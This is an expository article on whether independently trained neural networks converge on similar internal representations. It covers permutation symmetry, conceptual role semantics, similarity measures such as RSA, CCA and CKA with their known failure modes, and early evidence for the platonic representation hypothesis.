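# Do independently trained neural networks share meanings? The evidence from representational convergence

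## What two networks would have to share

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange their inputs in similar ways internally. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* recounts that researchers began looking for it in the mid-2010s, at first almost only in image models. The boldest version of the idea, the platonic representation hypothesis, is that capable models of every kind are approaching one shared way of representing the world. Convergence matters in practice because a discovery about the inside of one network is more useful if it also holds for others. It also bears on the old philosophical problem of how much two thinkers must have in common before they mean the same thing by a word.

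### Networks and independent training

A neural network is a system of simple units, arranged in layers, that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples to reduce a measured error, so nobody decides by hand what a particular unit should respond to.

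A network's representation of an input at a given layer is a vector, the list of activations of all the units in that layer. In a language model, the vector for "dog" is fairly close to the vectors for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that machine learning researchers use the word "representation" loosely, for any pattern of activation that correlates with something in the input, while philosophers usually require more. Every network has representations in the loose sense by definition, but whether they represent anything in the stricter sense remains open.

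Training starts from random weights. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines those initial weights and usually also the order of the training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, so a single run can produce several.

Two networks are independently trained if they come from separate runs that exchanged neither weights nor outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which develops statistical tests for whether one model derives from another, requires only separate random starting weights. It therefore counts a model as independent even if it was distilled from another, which means trained to imitate the other's outputs. That definition is too loose for studying convergence, since a distilled model may resemble the original merely through imitation. Under either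 definition, a fine-tuned model is not independent of its parent, because it continues training from the parent's weights. Neither definition requires separate data, so two independently trained language models may have been trained on the same web pages, which could explain any similarity between them.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models of the same design (OLMo, with 7 billion weights) on the same dataset, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They saved checkpoints after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens (word pieces). One of their tests pairs units across two models by how similarly they respond, then checks whether paired units tend to have the same position in the layer. At the four checkpoints the test gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.48, as expected for unrelated models. For Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which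 was fine-tuned from it, the p-value was smaller than the computer could store. The test therefore found no sign that unit 5 in one OLMo run corresponds to unit 5 in the other.

### Why raw activations cannot be compared

A very small network shows why. It takes in one number, x, and has two hidden units between the input and the output. The first passes on x if x is positive and otherwise gives 0; the second does the same with −x. The output is twice the first activation plus three times the second. An input of 1 gives the representation (1, 0) and the output 2, and an input of −1 gives the representation (0, 1) and the output 3.

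Suppose we now swap the two hidden units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The outputs are still 2 and 3, and the output for every other x is also unchanged. But the representation of 1 is now (0, 1), and that of −1 is (1, 0). Comparing the vectors directly would suggest that the second network represents 1 the way the first represents −1, although they are the same network with its hidden units listed in a different order.

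The general case is no harder. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … ,

with one term for each hidden unit. Here w and b are the unit's incoming weights and a constant, σ is the fixed function, and a holds the outgoing weights. Reordering the units reorders the terms of a sum, and the sum stays the same. For deeper networks, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the matching rule: replace the weight matrix Wᵢ of each layer by PᵢᵀWᵢPᵢ₋₁, where each P is a matrix that only shuffles positions. The factor on the right undoes the shuffle of the layer before, and the factor on the left applies the new one. With the input and output left in their own order, the network computes exactly what it did before. Robert Hecht-Nielsen made the observation in 1990, according to *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on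 Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), and Zhu and colleagues show that it holds for the gated layers of current language models too.

Ten hidden units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands of units. The usual training algorithms treat all hidden units alike, so if one shuffles the units' starting weights and changes nothing else, training produces the same network with its units in the shuffled order. The random seed therefore determines which position ends up with a given job. Vectors from networks of different sizes cannot even be matched position by position, because they have different lengths.

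The shuffle does not change the relations between representations. One way to measure these relations is the inner product, which multiplies two representations coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. In the small network above, the inner product of the representations of 1 and −1 is 0 both before and after the swap, and that of either representation with itself is 1 both times. The two versions therefore have the same similarity matrix, a table of the inner products for every pair of inputs. Studies of convergence compare tables like this, or something close to them, instead of the vectors. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the procedure to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

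### A word's meaning as its role

Philosophers of language had their own reasons for explaining meaning through relations. According to conceptual role semantics, the meaning of a representation is the part it plays in a thinker's perception, reasoning and decisions. Someone who understands the word "squirrel" is ready to go from "that is a squirrel" to "that is an animal" and to "that is not a building". They will apply the word when they see a bushy tail disappear up an oak, and may bring in the bird feeder as a result. On this theory, understanding the word consists in being prepared to make such transitions. Ned Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that a role includes what a thought would have led to in other circumstances as well as what it does lead to.

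One argument for conceptual role semantics is based on how people learn scientific terms. Block observes that nobody learns "force" and "mass" from definitions in words they already knew, because no such definitions exist. People learn the terms together, by using them to solve problems. Another argument, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, is that responding reliably to something cannot be enough for understanding it, or a thermostat would understand temperature. To have the concept red, one must also know that a red thing is coloured and is not blue. The theory is appealing as an account of systems that learn from text, and Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have argued that language models can learn conceptual roles without any direct contact with the world.

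It is unclear which transitions count toward a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces a chain from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". If every link belongs to the meaning, then the meaning of "squirrel" depends on the whole language, a view known as meaning holism. Counting only some links, such as "is an animal" but not "raids bird feeders", requires a principled line between links that fix a meaning and links that merely record a belief. W. V. Quine's attack on such a line in 1951 persuaded many philosophers that none exists. But the lack of a principled line is a weak argument for holism. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, notes that there is also no principled line between bald and not bald, and that this leads nobody to conclude that everyone is bald.

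If holism is nevertheless right, a person who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo changes what they mean by "elephant", and two people who differ in a single belief share no meanings. Two networks trained from different seeds will surely handle some input differently, so under strict holism they share no meanings either, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Most holists reply that similar meanings are enough for communication and for psychology. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this reply assumes what it should explain. The word "squirrel" has similar roles for two people if they make many of the same inferences with it. But they make the same inference from "squirrel" to "animal" only if they already mean the same thing by "animal". Paul Churchland described the states of neural systems as positions in a space. Fodor and Lepore similarly argued against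 him that a measure of distance within one space cannot be used to compare positions in two spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, answer the point about dimensions by comparing a word's neighbours instead of its coordinates. If a word keeps its 100 nearest neighbours from one space to another, that is some reason to think that both spaces represent it similarly, however many dimensions each has. Comparing similarity matrices works the same way. It also partly answers the charge of circularity, because an experimenter can pair items by feeding identical inputs to two networks, without first assuming that the networks share meanings. Block, who favours the appeal to similarity, conceded that nobody had specific suggestions about what the dimensions of similar meaning are. Experiments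 on convergence do at least produce a number for similarity, though it is less clear that this number measures similarity of meaning.

### Geometry, use and content

The statement that two networks represent squirrels in the same way can mean three different things. It can mean that the representations have the same geometry, so that inputs close together in one network are also close together in the other. It can mean that later computation in each network uses the representations in the same way, and that a given change in the representation has corresponding effects on what each network does. Or it can mean that the representations have the same content, so that both are mistaken if the animal they represent as a squirrel is actually a chipmunk.

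Most experiments measure geometry, which is the easiest of the three to study because it requires only a common set of inputs and a record of the activations. Testing how a network uses its representations requires intervening in the network, and determining their content also requires a theory of meaning. Further argument is therefore needed to infer similar use from similar geometry, and the same content from similar use.

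There are counterexamples to the step from geometry to use. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for a simple class of networks, those with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. They found that the same input-output behaviour is compatible with almost any arrangement of the hidden representations. For example, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that still solve the task perfectly but arrange the items' representations in the outline of an elephant.

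*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. A hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero still responds to inputs, so it contributes to the similarity matrix without affecting the output. If the unit is a ReLU, a common type used in the small network above, multiplying its incoming weights by 100 makes its activation 100 times larger and its contribution to every inner product 10,000 times larger. With enough scaling, the matrix reflects little except that unit. Copying such units from another network can make the two similarity matrices correlate as closely as one likes, even though the networks compute entirely different functions. Conversely, two networks can compute exactly the same function and have nearly uncorrelated matrices.

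These examples were constructed, and it isn't obvious why training would produce a network full of units that are highly active but don't affect the output. Theiss and colleagues show that, among equivalent networks, those with the smallest weights overall have no such units unless the network's function requires them. Under some further conditions, the geometry is then unique, and each feature is weighted by its contribution to the output. Braun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for networks whose outputs must withstand random changes to the weights. It may well be sound, then, to infer how a network uses its features from their geometry when the network is one that people actually train. But this depends on how training selects among solutions, and a similarity score contains no information about that.

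A network may use an internal state that still lacks content. Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a language model uses what its activations carry, with grammatical number as the example. Researchers train a simple classifier to read "singular" or "plural" off the activations, then remove that information and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. If it does, the model both carries the information and relies on it. But content also requires a standard by which the state could be incorrect, and the test does not provide one. Suppose flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and now and then a bee does too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never in error. Many philosophers therefore appeal to the state's function, meaning what evolution or learning selected it to do. Comparing two networks as they are now does not establish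 the functions of their states.

Reference adds a further difficulty. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, identical to Earth except that what its people call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. The word plays the same role in people's heads on both planets, but arguably refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Block describes two ways for a defender of conceptual roles to respond. One splits meaning into an internal role and an external reference. The other, due to Gilbert Harman, expands conceptual roles to include relations to things in the world. On either response, matching internal roles are not enough for shared meaning. Two language models, one trained on the writings of each planet, could have identical weights and activations, and their uses of "water" could still, on this view, refer to different substances.

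## How the geometry of two networks is compared

To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs, say 10,000 photographs, and record the activations at one layer of each. They put the first network's activations in a table X, with one row per photograph and one column per unit in the layer. Table Y holds the second network's activations, with the photographs in the same order and one column per unit, though the number of units may differ. Researchers usually center both tables by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. A similarity measure then computes a single number from X and Y.

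There are many such measures. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, a commentary on comparing brains and AI models, describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods". The measures differ mainly in which changes to a representation leave the score the same.

### Correlating distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with distances. For each pair of inputs i and j, one measures how far apart their representations are in the first network, dᵢⱼ, and in the second, eᵢⱼ. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this gives two lists of that length. The score is the correlation between the lists:

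RSA = corr(d, e).

Rotating or reflecting one network's cloud of points changes none of the distances, so the score stays the same. Doubling every activation doubles every distance, which does not affect a correlation. Stretching the cloud along one axis does change the score, because some distances grow more than others. Another version of RSA correlates the ranks of the distances, so squaring all the distances or taking their logarithms does not change the result.

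Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, used this procedure on neural networks ten years before it got its present name. Fodor and Lepore had objected to comparing spaces with different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell replied that if a point's meaning depends on its distances to other points, as Churchland held, it is enough to check whether those distances are the same in both spaces.

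In one experiment, small networks learned to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks came in four "species", each with a different input code. Three of the codes gave readings of the sample's light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or bumps of activity across a row of units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by color. Each species had five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. For every pair of networks within a species, the hidden-layer distances between samples had a correlation above 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 between the three species that received light readings, and somewhat lower between those species and the one that received list numbers.

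A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 with each other. The distances between their hidden-unit activations correlated only weakly with the distances between the raw inputs (0.23 for the decimal code), so the networks had not just copied their inputs. But agreement between the decimal and list-number species was only about 0.3 this time, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

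The correlations are probably high in large part because all the networks learned the same five labels. A network that has learned them will tend to put reds near other reds and away from blues. The experiment did show that one can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

Neuroscientists had a similar problem. To test a computer model against brain recordings, they would have to know which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron, or to which voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, avoided this by comparing tables of dissimilarities, and the method, known as RSA, has been popular in neuroscience since. Such a table omits what individual neurons do but keeps much other information. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear classifier uses only one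 direction through the cloud of points, while the full table of distances captures the information available in every direction, provided the noise is equal in all of them.

### Canonical correlation

It is debatable whether a stretched cloud should count as a different representation. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W with A⁻¹W, the product stays the same. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) therefore wanted a measure that invertible linear maps leave unchanged, and in *SVCCA* they used an old statistical technique, canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

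CCA looks for a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible over the inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xu, Yv),

where u and v hold the weights. It then looks for the next best pair, using only sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, or of their squares. Because the search runs over all weighted sums, an invertible linear map changes which weights win but not how well the winners correlate.

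Plain CCA counts every direction equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. SVCCA (the SV stands for "singular vector") first breaks each layer into principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, drops the rest as mostly noise, and applies CCA to what is left. Raghu and colleagues had evidence that a few directions carry most of the information a network uses. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 25 directions chosen by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units of a layer. SVCCA is less invariant than plain CCA, because stretching a layer can change which components are kept.

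In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection to measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. With three inputs and a layer of three units, an invertible linear map can turn almost any arrangement of the three representations into almost any other, so these measures treat them as equivalent. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a measure generally gives the same score whatever the layer represents. Some layers of image networks have more units than there are examples in the whole training set.

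"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that the scale of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, and training by gradient descent is sensitive to how the inputs are stretched. A measure that is unaffected by stretching gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest.

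### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It compares similarity matrices. With both tables centered, let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j in the first network, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the second. Then linear CKA is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all i and j. If one reads each matrix as a single long vector, this is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no unit of one network correlates with any unit of the other. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling do not affect it, but uneven stretching does. ("Linear" refers to the use of plain inner products. In RBF CKA, similarity falls off with distance instead, at a rate that the researcher chooses.)

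CKA and CCA are more alike than they look. Let uᵢ describe how the first network's i-th principal component varies over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along it. Let wⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second network, and p the number of units in the smaller layer. The average squared canonical correlation is then

CCA = Σ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / p,

where ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is an inner product, and linear CKA is

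CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²).

CKA is thus CCA with each pair of components weighted by its variances. Suppose two networks both encode the size and color of objects along uncorrelated directions. In one network, the activations have a variance of 100 along the size direction and 1 along the color direction, and in the other these variances are swapped. CCA gives 1, because both networks encode the same two quantities, but linear CKA gives 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

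*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes RSA as similar to CKA but with distances in place of inner products. If one squares the distances and centers the rows and columns of both distance tables, the cosine between the tables is exactly linear CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures by training ten networks of the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of each network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in every other network, assuming that the correct match was the layer in the same position. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time. SVCCA reached 15.1% at best, and CCA 10.6% or 1.4% depending on the averaging method, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, reached 45.4%. The measures differed much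 less on transformers, the design behind today's language models, where all of them did reasonably well.

This result strengthened the case for convergence, because earlier work had suggested that the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds had little in common. Kornblith and colleagues also found with CKA that wider networks resemble each other more. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 resembled networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, in their early layers but not in their later ones. In the layer just before the output, the agreement between two CIFAR-10 networks was confined to about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10, which suggests some caution about what the networks shared.

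### Neighbor overlap

The last measure uses only the closest items. For each input, one lists its k nearest neighbors in each network and takes the share of them that appears on both lists. The score is the average over all inputs:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |Nₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(yᵢ)| / k,

where Nₖ(xᵢ) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network and Nₖ(yᵢ) the set in the second. Any change of distances that preserves their order leaves the score the same. So do many changes that scramble the order, as long as every input keeps the same k neighbors. If one pairs the inputs at random, the expected score is k/(n − 1), as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show, whereas the chance baseline of CKA rises with the width of the layers.

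*RL's Razor* (2025) defines a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes the sums in CKA only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbors of each other in both networks.

The table shows which changes to one network leave each score the same, assuming ordinary (Euclidean) distances.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Order-preserving change of distances |
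|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | yes | yes | no | no |
| RSA with ranks | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same components survive the cut | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Neighbor overlap | yes | yes | no | yes |

### Three pairs on a line

A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. Model A has a single unit, so it places every item on a line: cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 10, truck at 11, pear at 20 and plum at 21. Model B swaps the vehicles and the fruit, so pear is at 10, plum at 11, car at 20 and truck at 21, while cat and dog stay where they were.

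In both models, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbors, as are car and truck, and pear and plum. Neighbor overlap at k = 1 is therefore 1, the maximum.

To compute linear CKA, we subtract the average position, 10.5, from each item's position. In the order cat, dog, car, truck, pear, plum, model A becomes (−10.5, −9.5, −0.5, 0.5, 9.5, 10.5) and model B becomes (−10.5, −9.5, 9.5, 10.5, −0.5, 0.5). The inner product of the two lists is 201.5, and the inner product of each list with itself is 401.5. Because each model has only one unit, linear CKA equals the squared correlation, (201.5/401.5)², which is about 0.25. RSA gives 0.37, or 0.32 with rank correlation. Even neighbor overlap drops to 0.5 at k = 2, because the second-nearest item to cat is car in A and pear in B.

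Whether A and B count as the same representation depends on what a later layer has to do. The same items are most alike in both, so a layer that only needed to find each item's closest match would work equally well on either. But a single threshold, at 15 say, separates fruit from everything else in A, while no single threshold can in B because the fruit is in the middle. For a layer that has to detect fruit, the low CKA score is the more informative of the two scores.

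The disagreement also depends on the points lying in a single dimension. If the three pairs are instead at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with one member of each pair directly above the other, exchanging two corners is a reflection, and every measure in the table gives 1.

The opposite disagreement, with high CKA and no neighbor overlap, is just as easy to produce. Suppose model C places four animals at 0, 1, 3 and 4, in the order cat, lion, dog, wolf, and four vehicles at 100, 101, 103 and 104, in the order bicycle, motorcycle, rowboat, speedboat. Model D swaps the middle two items in each group. In C, the cat's nearest neighbor is the lion and the dog's is the wolf. In D, the cat is next to the dog and the lion is next to the wolf, as if the animals were grouped by whether people keep them as pets. No item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so neighbor overlap at k =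 1 is 0. Linear CKA is still 0.999, because the gap between animals and vehicles is much larger than the distances within each group.

To say that two networks have "the same representation", one must therefore specify which differences do not matter. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on this literature, argues that most disagreements between the literature's papers are about what counts as the same, not about empirical facts. That seems only half right. The choice of measure depends on what one wants to know, but which scores track differences in what networks can do is an empirical question.

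### Testing the measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested linear CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the layer's activations. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, a classical measure, is the squared distance that remains after one cloud of points has been rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible.

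One test compared copies of BERT, an early language model, trained from different random seeds. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. If that were accurate, changing the seed would change a layer's representation more than moving several layers up or down. CKA did better on this test.

CKA did worst in a second test. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. For each measure, they recorded when the damaged layer became less similar to the original than the same layer of a copy trained from another seed. With CKA, this happened only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a sentence's sentiment from the activations, had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.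 The Procrustes distance reached this point at about 85% of components, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with the probe at 75%. CKA did poorly because it weights components by variance, so the small ones barely affect it even when they carry information the probe needs.

Ding and colleagues then built larger tests. In each, they took the best-performing representation in a collection and checked whether representations scored as less similar to it also differed more from it in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the language tests, where 1 is perfect agreement.

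| What varied | What performance measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to defeat word-matching shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
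| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

No measure does best on every test, though Procrustes is always close to the best. The third row, which matters most for convergence, covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint with different seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Similarity scores computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted those differences. Some of the variation between seeds is therefore real, and a measure that shows none fails to detect it. The scores predicted almost nothing in the last row, or on image networks tested with corrupted photographs. Two networks can therefore have similar representations by any of these measures and still behave differently on unusual inputs.

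Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how easily one can change a CKA score. Take a set of representations, leave a share r of them in place and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original set and the altered copy approaches

r/(1 − r) · ‖m‖²/s · √D,

where m is the average of the representations that stayed in place, s is the average squared length of all the original ones, and D estimates how many dimensions they effectively occupy. In model A from the example above, moving only the plum gives r = 5/6, m = −2.1, s = 66.9 and D = 1, so CKA falls toward 0.33 although the other five items have not moved. With a single outlier among tens of thousands of inputs, the limit is usually close to 0.

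Researchers tested CKA on a network trained on CIFAR-10 by moving part of the data in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered data dropped to almost 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. They could make all the layers look alike or all different, and even make the chart of scores resemble a Christmas tree, while accuracy went from 85.9% to about 85.4%. In one of the altered networks, they found that retraining had shifted some members of a single class away from everything else, much as the CKA formula would suggest.

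CKA can also overstate similarity. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of all three scored as fairly similar, though their filters (the small patterns that early layers detect) looked drastically different. This is hard to reconcile with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that trained networks resemble each other much more than they resemble untrained ones. The result may depend on the network's design.

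Most of these failures were constructed deliberately, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes may not arise in many applications. But outliers also occur naturally. Nguyen and colleagues traced a block of high similarity in the later layers of large image networks to a few dominant images. CKA is still worth using, but a CKA score is weak evidence without a second measure.

### Current practice

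Researchers still rely on the same few measures. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) lists RSA, CCA, CKA and Procrustes among the established alternatives to its own proposal. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, also includes stricter ones, such as a version of Procrustes that only allows units to be reordered, so even a rotation counts as a difference.

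The choice of measure sometimes matters little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with both RSA and CKA, and the results correlated at 0.91. However, CKA gave higher scores than RSA to a high-level visual region and lower scores to early visual areas, where the information is spread over many small components. Ding and colleagues found the same bias toward large components in BERT.

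CKA scores also depend on how many inputs are used and which ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed CKA between image models on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Scores from most versions of CKA stabilized at ten images per class, or 10,000 in total. The version most focused on short distances needed more images, and its scores varied more with the choice of images. When there are too few inputs for the number of units, ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version, which can go below 0.

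All these measures also share a limit that better statistics will not remove. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that scores like CCA and CKA give only a coarse view of how much two representations overlap, without identifying the features they share. Two language models could have a CKA of 0.9 because both separate code from prose, and the score would not show whether either distinguishes squirrels from chipmunks.

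## The platonic representation hypothesis and its first evidence

By 2024, researchers had found similar representations in many pairs of separately trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that these findings belong to a single trend. They wrote that networks with different training objectives, data and even kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They expected the convergence to increase as models grow and learn from more data and more tasks. The paper is a position paper, and its experiments are fairly small.

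The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of objects outside. The hypothesis compares models to the prisoners, and the photographs and texts they learn from to the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

### Two claims in one hypothesis

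The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that capable networks come to represent inputs in similar ways. Earlier work called this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The second claim is that these networks are converging on a statistical model of the world that produced the data.

The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because language models trained on the same web pages may share only the quirks of those pages. Agreement between a model trained only on text and one trained only on photographs is harder to explain this way, which is why Huh and colleagues rely so heavily on that comparison.

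The second claim is less clear. Huh and colleagues speak of representing the joint distribution over events in the world, that is, how probable each combination of events is. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. That is a fair criticism of this general wording, but Huh and colleagues also offer a more exact candidate, a representation in which the inner product of two events' representations equals, up to a constant, the events' pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. They derive this only for an idealized world and describe it as one candidate among others. The claim is still testable in principle, because a network either has this property or lacks it.

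### Vision models that transfer well

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues checked whether better vision models have more similar representations. They tested 78 models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on each model's representations and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the neighbor overlap within each group, using ten neighbors and 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of photographs of places. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

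The choice of models makes this result hard to interpret. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets, an image network design older than the vision transformer, trained contrastively. In contrastive training, a network learns to give similar representations to related views, such as two crops of one photograph, and different representations to unrelated ones. The other 18 were 17 vision transformers and one ResNet with random weights. The sixty ResNets came in two sizes. Within each size, each model was trained on a different dataset, and many of the datasets consisted of synthetic images. A network that has seen only artificial patterns will probably do badly on the benchmark and also represent photographs in an unusual way. That alone could produce the trend, even if competence had no effect on similarity. Comparing strong and weak models trained on the same data would be more informative.

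### Images and their captions

Vision models and language models cannot take the same inputs, so for the second experiment Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then computed neighbor overlap, treating each image and its caption as one item. If a vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse near one of a pier, the overlap is higher when the language model also places the lighthouse's caption near the pier's.

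Huh and colleagues ranked 11 language models (by Quanta Magazine's count) from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families by how well they predicted ordinary web text. The better a model predicted text, the more its neighborhoods matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so even the best-matched pair of models shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbors on average. Pairing images and captions at random would give an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

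CLIP's representations matched those of language models more closely than the other vision models' did, which is unsurprising because CLIP was trained on images together with their captions. The match weakened after CLIP was fine-tuned on image classification. DINOv2 is a better test of the hypothesis because it was trained on images alone.

The scores depended partly on how Huh and colleagues measured alignment. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The highest of many scores will be above 0.01 even for unrelated models, and Gröger and colleagues later recalibrated the scores with a stricter baseline. Huh and colleagues also represented each caption by an average over all its tokens. The last token alone, where a language model makes its prediction, gave no strong sign of alignment.

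The third choice was the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. The trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbors. They defend neighbor overlap by arguing that it may not matter exactly how similarly a model represents an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, and they reported the weak result openly, but choosing this measure narrows what the experiment supports. Better models match more closely on which few items are most alike, but they may still differ in the overall arrangement, like the two models in the earlier example that grouped the same pairs but put the vehicles and the fruit in different places.

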